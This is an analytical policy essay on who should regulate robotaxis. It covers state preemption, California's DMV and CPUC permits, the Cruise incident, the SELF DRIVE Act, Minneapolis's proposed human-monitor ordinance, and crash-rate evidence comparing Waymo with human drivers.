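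So far the states have mostly decided. *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide from the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO), describes three arrangements. Texas, Florida and some other states bar cities from regulating any part of robotaxi testing or operation. California runs a state permit system that supersedes local permits. Washington and Illinois are still working out their rules, and NACTO expects them to give cities some authority. Illinois law, however, already forbids cities to ban automated vehicles.

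Texas took the power to license robotaxis from its cities in 2017, the year it also overrode Austin's ride-hailing rules, and at first required very little of the companies. Since 28 May 2026 a company has needed authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department to run driverless cars commercially, and Austin has no say in the decision. The company must declare that its cars are registered and insured, and that they can obey traffic law, record data and stop safely if the system fails. It must also give the state a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the cars. The department can restrict or withdraw the authorisation if the cars endanger the public. This is quality licensing, but it is fairly undemanding because the state relies mostly on the company's own declaration.

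### Two permits in California

California's legislature put the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in charge of automated cars on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which created the ride-hailing licence in 2013, regulates passenger service. A robotaxi company needs permits from both and must get the DMV's first.

The DMV looks at the vehicle and how it drives. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the stages under its current rules, which date from April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver in the car, then without one, before it may apply to operate commercially. It must cover 50,000 miles at each testing stage and prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The DMV also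 approves the car's operational design domain, including its area, roads, hours, weather and speeds.

The CPUC then treats the company as a charter-party carrier, the legal category for limousines. It has separate programmes for pilots and for full commercial service, each with or without a human driver. To charge for driverless rides, a company must submit a passenger safety plan, and the commissioners vote on its first application. Staff can approve later changes, such as a larger territory. If the DMV suspends a company's permit, its permission from the CPUC stops automatically. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a draft that one commissioner proposed in September 2026 to tidy up the system, describes much of this.

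Some of the commission's rules still assume a human driver. Its 19-point inspection covers windshield wipers, rear-view mirrors and the speedometer. Zoox's purpose-built vehicle has none of these, so the company had to ask for an exemption. The limousine category can also let a company avoid scrutiny. Tesla runs a "Robotaxi" service in the San Francisco Bay Area with a person in the driver's seat. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla holds only the ordinary charter permit, so it doesn't have to file the quarterly data required of Waymo and Zoox.

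Neither agency's main job is to consider how many cars San Francisco's streets can take. The city can file comments, like any other interested party, and these sometimes have an effect. Los Angeles, Santa Monica and San Francisco all asked the commission to publish more about where and when companies may drive, and the September draft would do that. Los Angeles also wanted companies to complete a new 30-day attestation when they added new types of road, such as freeways. The draft rejected this on the grounds that established companies already have experience on California's roads.

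A robotaxi company needs an airport's written permission before it can serve passengers there. San Francisco owns its international airport, so the city can refuse robotaxi service there, although it can't do so on its streets.

### Cruise gets its permit

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, applied in November 2021 to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. The commission's approval took effect in June 2022, according to the CPUC list of filings, and allowed paid rides in part of the city at night. In December 2022 Cruise and its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, asked to run paid services throughout the city at all hours.

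City officials spent months asking the state to delay. The Verge reported that the transit agency and the fire and police departments had complained that robotaxis stopped traffic, blocked buses or obstructed emergency vehicles. The commission's president, Alice Busching Reynolds, replied that the commission had to base its decision on the evidence and on "the proper scope of our authority". On 10 August 2023 the commissioners voted three to one to approve both companies.

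A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and the company agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. San Francisco got a limit on Cruise's fleet within days of losing the vote, but only because a state agency asked for one.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in the city centre and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, but struck her and stopped on top of her. Its software then tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

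In its first public account, Cruise described the human driver's collision and its own car's braking, but left out the dragging. The next day the company met officials from the city, the DMV and the federal road safety agency. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video.

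Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video, but that poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly. The staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it, because they had decided to rely on the video to show it. The investigators blamed this mostly on poor judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no evidence that staff had set out to deceive regulators. Cruise paid for the investigation, but the report doesn't seem to be a whitewash, since its findings were embarrassing to the company.

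On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC suspended the permit it had issued the same day. Cruise later paid penalties of $112,500 to the commission and $1.5 million to the federal safety agency, plus a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. Losing the permits hurt the company much more than these penalties, as it never resumed driverless service in San Francisco. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

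### What San Francisco could not do

San Francisco couldn't refuse Cruise a licence, limit its fleet, attach conditions or suspend it. Its police couldn't ticket the cars for moving violations, because state law was written for cars with drivers who could receive the ticket. The city could complain, ask the commission to reconsider, and sue.

It did sue over the permit that the commission had given Waymo at the same meeting, but it lost. A state appeal court held in 2025 that Waymo had met the commission's published requirements and that the commission had not exceeded its authority, according to Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*. In 2024 a state senator, Dave Cortese, proposed a law to let cities regulate robotaxis, but he withdrew it after other legislators weakened it.

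The crash is only modest evidence for giving the city a veto. San Francisco had complained mainly about blocked streets, and nobody there had predicted that a car might pull over with a person underneath it. The car was also empty, and a company with a DMV permit could drive empty cars there whatever the commission decided about paying passengers. Even a refusal in August might not have prevented the crash.

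The Cruise case is better evidence that regulators need a right to the data. The DMV had more power over Cruise than anyone else, yet the agency took over a week to find out what the car had done. A city with a veto but no right to the data would have been no better off. The case also shows the advantage of a licence that a regulator can suspend quickly. Three weeks after the crash, Cruise had no driverless cars on California's roads, while the fines took many months.

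### What changed in 2026

California's new rules give local officials some of the help San Francisco had wanted. According to the law firm Covington (2026), police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" since 1 July 2026 when they see a robotaxi break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits during a fire or similar incident, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes.

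The DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or stop it driving in some weather, when public safety requires it. Cities once put many of the same restrictions in their taxi licences, but a city now has to persuade the DMV to impose them.

By August 2026 Waymo's fleet had grown to about 3,000 cars in 11 US cities. On 14 August CPUC staff approved a filing, first made in January, that allowed the company to charge for driverless rides in 18 counties (CPUC, 2026). This approval came in a letter from staff, whereas in 2023 San Francisco's officials had at least been able to make their case to the commissioners before they voted.

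San Francisco has since taken its complaints about Waymo to Congress, after traffic jams on the Fourth of July and malfunctions during power cuts (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). City leaders backed a bill from Kevin Mullin, a Bay Area congressman, that would set national standards to keep robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*). So cities don't always insist on writing the rules themselves, and San Francisco seems to care more about whether somebody will enforce them.

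### Reading the SELF DRIVE Act

Another bill before Congress would take power from states and cities. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would require every manufacturer of an automated driving system to develop a safety case. In return, it would preempt two kinds of state and local law.

The first is any law that prohibits, "in whole or in part", making, selling, importing or introducing into interstate commerce an automated vehicle whose manufacturer has developed a safety case. The second is any law that requires manufacturers to report serious crashes to a state or city.

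The manufacturer would have to develop the safety case and give it to federal officials if they asked, but nobody would have to approve it, or even read it, before it overrode a city's ban. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called these requirements "problematic" at a hearing in January.

The bill would preserve state and local authority over traffic laws, vehicle registration, safety and emissions inspections, congestion management, insurance, general consumer protection and the environment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), a revision dated 8 February, would also preserve authority over how vehicles operate, if that authority is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the automated system.

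None of these exceptions would give a city a power that its state has withheld, so the last column below applies only to cities whose states let them regulate robotaxis. That column is a reading of the text, which no court has interpreted.

| Local rule | Austin today | San Francisco today | Under the SELF DRIVE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on robotaxis | Not allowed | Not allowed | Probably blocked |
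| Human monitor in every car | Not allowed | Not allowed | Doubtful |
| Limit on the fleet | Not allowed | Only the state can set one | Probably allowed if it targets congestion |
| Congestion fee | Not allowed | State law allows a tax on fares | Allowed |

A court could easily treat a city's ban on robotaxis as a prohibition "in part", because robotaxi companies mostly run their own cars and bring them into commerce by putting them on the street. The city would point out that the clause protects making and selling vehicles and doesn't mention operating them, so Waymo could still build its cars and sell them elsewhere. The new exception for vehicle operation wouldn't help the city much, because a ban on driverless cars is a ban on a design. Closing a street to all cars would be much safer legally, since that is an ordinary traffic law.

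A rule requiring a human monitor, which Minneapolis almost adopted in 2026, is the hardest of the four. It doesn't stop anyone selling a driverless car, but it removes most of the reason to buy one. Under the February text, whether the exception covers the rule could depend on the city's motive. If the council says it wants a monitor because the software makes mistakes, the rule is plainly related to the performance of the system, and the exception doesn't cover it. The rule is arguably unrelated to performance if the council says it wants to preserve jobs. An openly protectionist rule might therefore fare better than one meant for safety. A court might avoid this result by looking only at the rule's effect, which is to put a person in a car designed to run without one.

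A fleet limit has a better chance, because the bill expressly protects congestion management. A city would want traffic measurements to support its number, and would do better to limit all vehicles for hire than to single out robotaxis. If its limit were low enough to make a service impossible, a company could call it a ban under another name. (The bill itself would let federal officials limit the number of test vehicles place by place, when a manufacturer carries passengers in cars that don't meet existing standards.)

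A congestion fee prohibits nothing and fits the exception almost exactly. San Francisco already has something close to one. In 2019, with the state's permission, its voters approved a tax on ride-hailing fares that also covers robotaxis. The top rate is 3.25 percent, or 65 cents on a $20 fare. The tax targets congestion only crudely, because the rate is the same at five in the afternoon as at three in the morning, but it doesn't force any robotaxi company to leave the city.

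The bill's ban on state crash reporting has had less attention but could matter just as much. Manufacturers would report serious crashes to a national database within 30 days, or within 10 days of hearing about the crash if that is later. State agencies could then get the information from the database. Cruise's crash was on 2 October and the DMV suspended the company on 24 October, so under the bill's timetable Cruise's report might not have been due for another week. The DMV could still have acted on police or news reports, but it couldn't have required Cruise to report sooner. One of its two grounds for the suspension was what Cruise had told it.

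### Two bills in Congress

A House subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026. Every Democrat voted against it, including Debbie Dingell of Michigan, who had helped write it and then withdrew her sponsorship. The National Governors Association worried that states would lose authority, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. Similar bills from the same two sponsors failed in 2017, 2020 and 2021.

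People sometimes confuse it with the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill that has advanced much more easily. The House transportation committee approved that bill by 62 votes to 2 in May. But its rules for automated driving cover only commercial motor vehicles in interstate commerce. Federal law defines these as heavy trucks, larger passenger vehicles and vehicles carrying dangerous goods in quantity, so an ordinary robotaxi is too small to be covered.

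*House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) explains that the truck framework is stricter in some respects. Its safety case would have to show that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. It would also require a human on board when an automated vehicle carries hazardous materials or mainly children. Members of both parties were evidently willing to require human monitors where a crash would be especially bad, which is narrower than requiring one in every robotaxi.

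Neither bill seems likely to settle the matter soon. In June the parties on the committee responsible for the SELF DRIVE Act still hadn't reached an agreement, though the committee's leaders hoped to add the bill to the larger transport package. Some senators also wanted that package to cover passenger cars, the Miami Herald reported. By mid-November the BUILD America 250 Act had not become law. Democrats had just won the House, and campaigners wanted them to drop the bill and start again, but Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the transportation committee, said there wasn't time (Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

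Federal regulators may act first. In July the Trump administration was working on new requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

### Local consent in Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets local government veto a passenger service, but the national government decides whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive itself. The vehicle must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. A company that wants to carry passengers can then apply for a permit, which lasts up to five years and replaces the usual taxi, private hire or bus licences.

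If the service would resemble a taxi or private hire service, ministers can't grant the permit without the consent of every taxi licensing authority in the area. London has one such authority, Transport for London, which kept Uber on short licences. Greater Manchester has ten, so a company that wanted to cover the whole conurbation would need ten consents. If one council refused, the company might have to leave that council's area out of its service. Ministers must also consult the emergency services and the authorities that manage the roads, but these have no veto.

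In 2025 the government said it would open the permit scheme to pilot projects in spring 2026 and bring the rest of the Act into force in late 2027. It is too early to tell whether councils will use their power of consent to protect passengers or taxi drivers, or will hardly use it.

China relies much more on its cities. A company typically gets permission from a city government to test on certain roads, then to carry passengers, and then to charge them. In Beijing the safety operator moved in stages from the driver's seat to the passenger seat and eventually out of the car. In August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing let the technology company Baidu charge for rides with nobody in the front seats, and Shenzhen's own law on automated vehicles took effect. National guidelines from December 2023 allow a taxi with no safety operator on board to rely on a remote one, if the city government consents. Each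 remote operator may look after at most three cars.

Local control doesn't always mean more restriction. Chinese cities have often approved robotaxis faster than American ones, because they compete to attract technology companies and their leaders don't need taxi drivers' votes. When a Wuhan taxi company asked for limits on Baidu's robotaxis in 2024, the service kept growing. An American city council would probably have found the request harder to ignore.

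### How much should a city decide?

The best argument against local licensing is that a vehicle may need a separate licence for each city it passes through, an argument Illinois judges accepted for number plates a century ago. The nine counties around San Francisco Bay contain 101 cities and towns, and a robotaxi going from San Francisco to San Jose could pass through a dozen or more. If each required its own permit, the company might need every one of those permits for a single trip. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, blames inconsistent state laws for slowing the spread of automated vehicles (Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*), and city permits would add to the inconsistency.

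This argument is strong for anything built into the car but much weaker for rules about particular streets. Human drivers already cope with parking rules and turn restrictions that change from one town to the next, and a robotaxi can store all of them. Under the SELF DRIVE Act itself, an automated system would be expected to be able to comply with local traffic laws.

Cities also lack expertise. Few have anyone who could find the flaw in a safety case thousands of pages long, and a hundred cities reading the same one would waste a lot of effort. NACTO admits that cities mostly do their robotaxi work by taking staff off other projects. Preemption is partly responsible, because a city that can't charge a licence fee has no fee income to hire specialists with. NACTO also says that city staff rarely get the data they need to judge how robotaxis affect safety or congestion.

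Cities do know their own streets. The fire department knows which lane its engines need, and the transit agency knows which blocked corner delays a whole bus line. San Francisco's complaints in 2023 were about these problems. The DMV's new emergency zones suggest that the state accepted some of those complaints, though it took almost three years. A local regulator might have acted faster, and local voters could have punished it if it hadn't. The governor appoints the members of the CPUC, so San Franciscans who dislike their decisions have no direct way to remove them.

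Local incumbents are a danger too. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers are concentrated in cities, and Atlanta's treatment of the jitneys shows how far a council will go to protect an established business. However, moving the decision to the state capital may only change who has influence. In Texas it favoured the newcomers, Uber and Lyft. Robotaxi companies are larger still, and their trade association wants Congress to set a comprehensive national policy (Farrah, *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, 2026). Some other large businesses prefer to keep the states involved, and two insurers' associations told the Senate so in February (Insurance Journal, *Safety, State Involvement Should Be Central to AV Regulation, Says Trades*, 2026).

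The national government or the state should probably decide whether a driving system is safe, because the answer takes expertise to work out and is mostly the same everywhere. Cities should be able to charge for the use of crowded streets, close them in an emergency and control the kerb. They should also get crash and stoppage data promptly, and have a right to a quick answer when they ask the state to restrict or suspend a company. Cities would not have the veto they have in Britain, the power taxi drivers would find most useful. The drawback is that a city with good reasons to refuse a service would have to convince a higher level of government, as San Francisco tried and failed to do in August 2023.

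## Are city proposals to restrict robotaxis about safety or about jobs?

Minneapolis tried to regulate robotaxis without knowing whether it had the power to. In September 2026, four of its 13 council members proposed an ordinance that would mainly require robotaxi companies to get a city licence and put a human monitor behind the wheel of each car. The monitor would have to be a licensed driver, earn at least the minimum wage and have "immediate access to controls for steering, braking, and acceleration" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*).

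The sponsors of the Minneapolis proposal said they wanted both to keep people safe and to protect the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers. One sponsor, Robin Wonsley, called the ordinance "very basic protection" while the city worked out fuller rules. Another council member, Jamal Osman, argued that drivers spend their earnings locally, while money spent on Waymo rides goes "back to Silicon Valley". Both spoke to MPR News for *Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions as Waymo test-driving continues* (2026).

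Waymo called the proposal a "de facto ban". That fairly describes its likely effect, because a robotaxi company saves little if it has to pay someone to sit in every car. At the time, Waymo was only testing in the city, with people at the wheel and no passengers.

A committee approved the ordinance 7–4 (MPR News, *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote*, 2026), and the full council passed it on 1 October. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. He wanted the state to take the lead and said the rule "doesn't make sense" (Longworth, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*, 2026). On 15 October the council voted 7–5 to override the veto, but that majority was not enough (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). Wonsley told MPR News that supporters would try again.

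A Minneapolis legislator had already proposed requiring a human operator for self-driving cars across Minnesota while the state developed its policy, but the bill stalled in a House committee in March, according to KAXE's *Self-driving car regulations stall in Minnesota House committee* (2026). The City of Minneapolis (2026) wrote to the committee to oppose a different bill, which would have stopped cities from regulating robotaxis at all.

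### Boston, New York and others

Rogelberg wrote that no other American city had proposed anything similar, but Boston had. Its proposed ordinance combines a study of robotaxis, an advisory board with seats for unions, and a requirement for a human operator in each car.

St. Paul, next door to Minneapolis, chose to study the question first. On 14 October its council asked the city's planning commission to suggest rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protection. The council president, Rebecca Noecker, said human monitors might be the answer but it was too early to tell. She thought St. Paul had "breathing room" because no company was about to launch there, according to MPR News' *Driverless vehicles, rideshares like Waymo, could see regulation in St. Paul* (2026). San Diego's council passed a resolution in September asking for local control.

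New York law already keeps robotaxis out, so opponents only had to block changes to it. In February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal, opposed by drivers' unions, to allow robotaxis outside New York City. A City Journal opinion piece that favours robotaxis says they remain illegal in the state mainly because of worry about drivers' jobs. A robotaxi bill in the District of Columbia has also stalled.

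### What the crash record shows

The best independent evidence on safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. It covers about 50 million driverless miles and about 222 billion miles driven by people in the same areas.

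It was hard to decide which incidents to count, because robotaxi companies had to tell federal regulators about almost any contact during those years, however slight, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore judged from the companies' accounts whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Of 372 incidents involving driverless Waymos, they chose "yes" or "maybe" for 64. They left freeways out of both sides of the comparison because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time.

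| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Someone injured | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hit the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Hit a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
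| Hit a cyclist, or a cyclist hit it | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

A ratio of 0.32 means that Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The confidence interval gives the range of ratios consistent with the data, and where it includes 1, the difference could be due to chance. The overall and injury results are solid. The pedestrian and cyclist results are based on four crashes, too few to show much.

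The study also provides little evidence about deaths. No Waymo was in a fatal crash during those years, but human drivers would average only about one fatal crash over 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes.

Deciding which crashes were too minor to count took judgement, but errors of judgement are unlikely to explain the result. The difference would disappear only if about 139 of the 308 excluded driverless Waymo incidents, or nearly half, should have been counted.

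Waymo's own figures are more recent and cover far more driving. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in the same four areas and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a difference of 82 percent. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82 percent lower, and crashes with a serious injury or death were 95 percent lower. (Waymo's researchers had only 7.1 million miles to work with in 2024, so older percentages are mostly of historical interest.)

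The serious-injury figure gets the most attention but is the least precise of the three. It works out to about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58, so few that the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. Waymo's larger numbers do provide evidence about people outside the car, which the IIHS study had little of. Waymo's cars were in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had 93, and in nine that injured a cyclist, where human drivers would have had 65.

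### Which human drivers?

A percentage like this depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Waymo uses police-reported crashes from the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be crowded and have more crashes. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the 32 percent that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82 percent reduction would be about 74 percent.

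The choice of human baseline matters most in San Francisco. Waymo calculates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27, but their figure covers a much wider area that includes Oakland and other suburbs. Waymo's cars have 0.67 in the city, which is 90 percent below Waymo's human baseline and 47 percent below Teoh's. Waymo's baseline is probably fairer for a fleet that spent most of those years in the city, but a council should know how much the estimated safety advantage depends on it.

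Empty cars also lower the injury figures. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so fewer people could be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 28 percent of the more serious driverless crashes across several companies injured someone, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. The robotaxi figure was 44 percent when someone was inside, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the software drives well.

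Jang's other results suggest that it does. Among crashes that met the same threshold of seriousness, robotaxis hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. Human drivers hit the vehicle in front about as often as they were hit from behind. Robotaxis also had a much smaller share of single-vehicle crashes and of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path. Most of the driverless crashes in the study were Waymo's, so it provides little evidence about newer companies.

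None of this research is fully independent. Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a guide to such studies with Waymo researchers, and only Waymo knows how many miles its cars have driven. The companies also supply the accounts of each crash. Jang had an AI model classify these accounts and checked its answers against the recorded damage. In 26 crashes the damage showed that the robotaxi had hit the other party, but the model identified this in only seven, because it tended to follow the company's framing.

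Before the IIHS study, critics rightly objected that nearly all the analysis of Waymo's safety came from Waymo itself. A journalist quoted in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that outsiders could have used the public data but "no one else has picked up the baton". The IIHS has now done so and reached a conclusion similar to Waymo's, though it found a smaller overall reduction in crashes.

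IIHS president David Harkey warned in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present federal system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion of robotaxis. Companies other than Waymo don't publish the miles they drive, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) also complains that the public has no common standard for judging the companies' claims. Waymo's record is a good reason to let Waymo operate, but a city can learn almost nothing from it about the safety of Tesla or Zoox.

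It also doesn't show how safely the cars would drive in Minneapolis's snow. Waymo says that none of the cities in its data gets much snow. The company began testing in the Twin Cities with fewer than ten cars, too few to settle the question through crash rates. Ten cars driving 100 miles a day would cover 90,000 miles in a 90-day winter. At the rate in the IIHS study, average human drivers would have about a third of a crash over that distance.

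### The comparison New York retracted

Robotaxis would mostly replace professional drivers, so a city might reasonably compare them with those drivers rather than with all drivers. A July 2026 report by Open Plans, a group that campaigns to reduce driving in New York, and a research programme at Hunter College attempted this comparison. It claimed that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury was one and a half times that of New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts.

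The researchers have since retracted that analysis, citing discrepancies in the city's data (Nessen 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*). It was already weak because the comparison included only three Waymo crashes. In one, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles an hour hit a line of cars at a red light, killing someone in another car, which then bumped an empty Waymo (Miller 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). Open Plans now calls Waymo's early safety record "encouraging" (*How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*).

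It is still worth asking whether robotaxis are safer than professional drivers. Professional drivers would have to crash 68 percent less often than average to match Waymo's rate in the IIHS study, and nobody has shown that they do. Waymo says no public data exist for comparing it with professional drivers across a wide range of crashes. Cities could collect those data, because they license for-hire drivers and can require their companies to report miles and crashes. Open Plans wants New York to make robotaxi companies compare themselves with professional drivers before it licenses them.

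### What crash rates miss

Crash statistics don't count a robotaxi that blocks a street without hitting anything. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco, and stalled Waymos blocked streets until the company suspended service. The city had more trouble with traffic jams on 4 July 2026. In March 2026 a Waymo in Austin blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev, an unofficial copy of a Verge article. According to the article, such delays rarely appear in the data that companies must give the federal government.

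A rate per mile is also a poor measure of failures that happen all at once, because the average over a year could look excellent even if hundreds of cars stopped in the same hour. That can happen when dark traffic lights confuse the software that runs every car in a fleet, whereas a confused human driver stops only one car. Fire engines are likely to need the road in that same hour.

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly passed stopped school buses, which drivers must not do while children are getting on or off. The company issued a recall over this in December 2025, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update. In April 2026, Streetsblog NYC (2026) still listed Austin and Atlanta as places where the violations continued. These violations don't count as crashes unless the car hits something, but a child stepping out from behind a bus is one of the situations parents and councils care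 about most.

Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Streetsblog NYC that a big change to the software can bring new problems. Crash rates built up over several years average together many versions of the software, some no longer in use. Waymo also had to recall its entire US fleet because its cars could drive at speed through freeway work zones. Both the IIHS study and Waymo's comparison leave out freeways, so this fault would not have shown up in either.

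Cyclists also complain that Waymos stop in bike lanes to let passengers in and out. One cyclist in San Francisco is suing after a passenger opened a door into them. A campaigner quoted by Streetsblog NYC said the companies treat stopping there as normal practice, and human taxi drivers do it too, so it isn't a software fault. A city could deal with it by fining the company and setting aside more kerb space for pick-ups.

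Robotaxis may also add traffic. Open Plans calculated in its original release, *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, that a Waymo in California drives 1.71 miles for every mile it carries a passenger, compared with 1.49 for New York's app-based cars. That would mean almost 15 percent more driving for the same trips. The retraction covered only the safety comparison, but this figure also calls for caution because New York is much denser, so the next passenger is usually closer.

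A shortage of parking could make the problem worse. Waymos spend an estimated 58 percent of their waiting time parked, but Open Plans thinks they would struggle to find spaces in New York. If they could park for only 33 percent of that time, they would drive 37 percent more empty miles.

Extra driving would not cancel the safety benefit. If robotaxis crash 68 percent less per mile and drive 15 percent further, they still have about 63 percent fewer crashes in total. Congestion is the bigger worry, and a human monitor would not reduce it.

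### Sorting the rules

| Proposed rule | Main target | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Human monitor in every car (Minneapolis, Boston) | Lost work | Weak as a crash measure; some use against stalled cars |
| Minimum wage for monitors (Minneapolis) | Lost work | Unrelated to safety |
| Company licence (Minneapolis) | Depends on its conditions | Strong if it brings data and a power to suspend |
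| Study before new rules (St. Paul, Boston) | Hazards, traffic and jobs | Strong where local conditions are new, such as snow |
| Advisory board with union seats (Boston) | Mostly lost work | Gives drivers a voice, but could also give them a way to delay |
| Fees on driving, limits in dense districts (Open Plans) | Street-management cost | Plausible, but needs local traffic data |
| Local control (San Diego) | None by itself | Depends on what the city does with it |

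The rule requiring a human monitor is the hardest to classify, because its supporters defend it as protecting both safety and jobs. Nobody can tell from public data whether monitors prevent crashes, because Waymo publishes mileage only for cars with no human driver, which leaves no crash rate for supervised cars to compare. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising partial automation in ordinary cars makes drivers less attentive, and the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver on board.

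A monitor in the driver's seat would be more useful for moving a stalled car out of an ambulance's way or stopping a car from passing a school bus. But a city could get much of this benefit by requiring the company to clear a blocked lane within a few minutes and fining it when it fails, as California has begun to do with emergency response times.

Snow is the best safety argument for a monitor in Minneapolis. The city could have required one during a company's first winters and dropped the requirement once the cars had shown they could handle snow. With so few crashes to judge by, it would have to look at how often the monitors took over and why. The ordinance, as reported, applied to every company in every season and gave companies with good records no way to end the requirement.

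The monitor requirement looks mostly like a rule for protecting incumbents under the tests of capture applied earlier to taxi caps. Drivers helped to ask for it, and narrower rules would meet most of its safety aims. But its sponsors spoke openly about protecting jobs, and ride-hailing drivers are not a rich industry buying favours from regulators.

### The drivers' case

Drivers argue that robotaxis threaten their livelihoods, an objection that applies even if the vehicles are safe. Said Mohamed, who drives for Uber and Lyft and helps organise other drivers, told MPR News that many of them "have invested their entire life in this industry". They bought cars and planned their families' budgets around the work. Some will still owe money on those cars when they lose their fares. Abdikani Ali, who drives people to work, medical appointments and the airport, said at a press conference in St.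 Paul that new technology should not cost local workers their livelihoods.

Immigrants make up more than half of Minnesota's ride-hailing drivers. Many could start driving without local contacts or qualifications, so they may find it hard to get another job. As contractors, they usually can't claim ordinary unemployment insurance. Passengers, shareholders and everyone who avoids a crash would share the gains from robotaxis, while a few thousand households would bear most of the losses.

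Hwa Jeong Kim, a St. Paul council member, cited a study that estimated that drivers contribute $561 million in economic output and $43 million in taxes to the state. Those figures cover the whole trade, so they overstate what would be lost to robotaxis. Some drivers would find other work, and passengers who paid less for rides would spend the savings elsewhere. Rogelberg reports that Goldman Sachs projects robotaxis will have about 8 percent of the US ride-hailing market by 2030. If Minnesota matched that share and every robotaxi trip replaced a driver's, the state would lose about $45 million in economic output, before accounting for drivers' new jobs and passengers' other spending. Robotaxis could spread faster than projected, however. Waymo's fleet grew from 700 cars in early 2025 to about 4,000 by September 2026.

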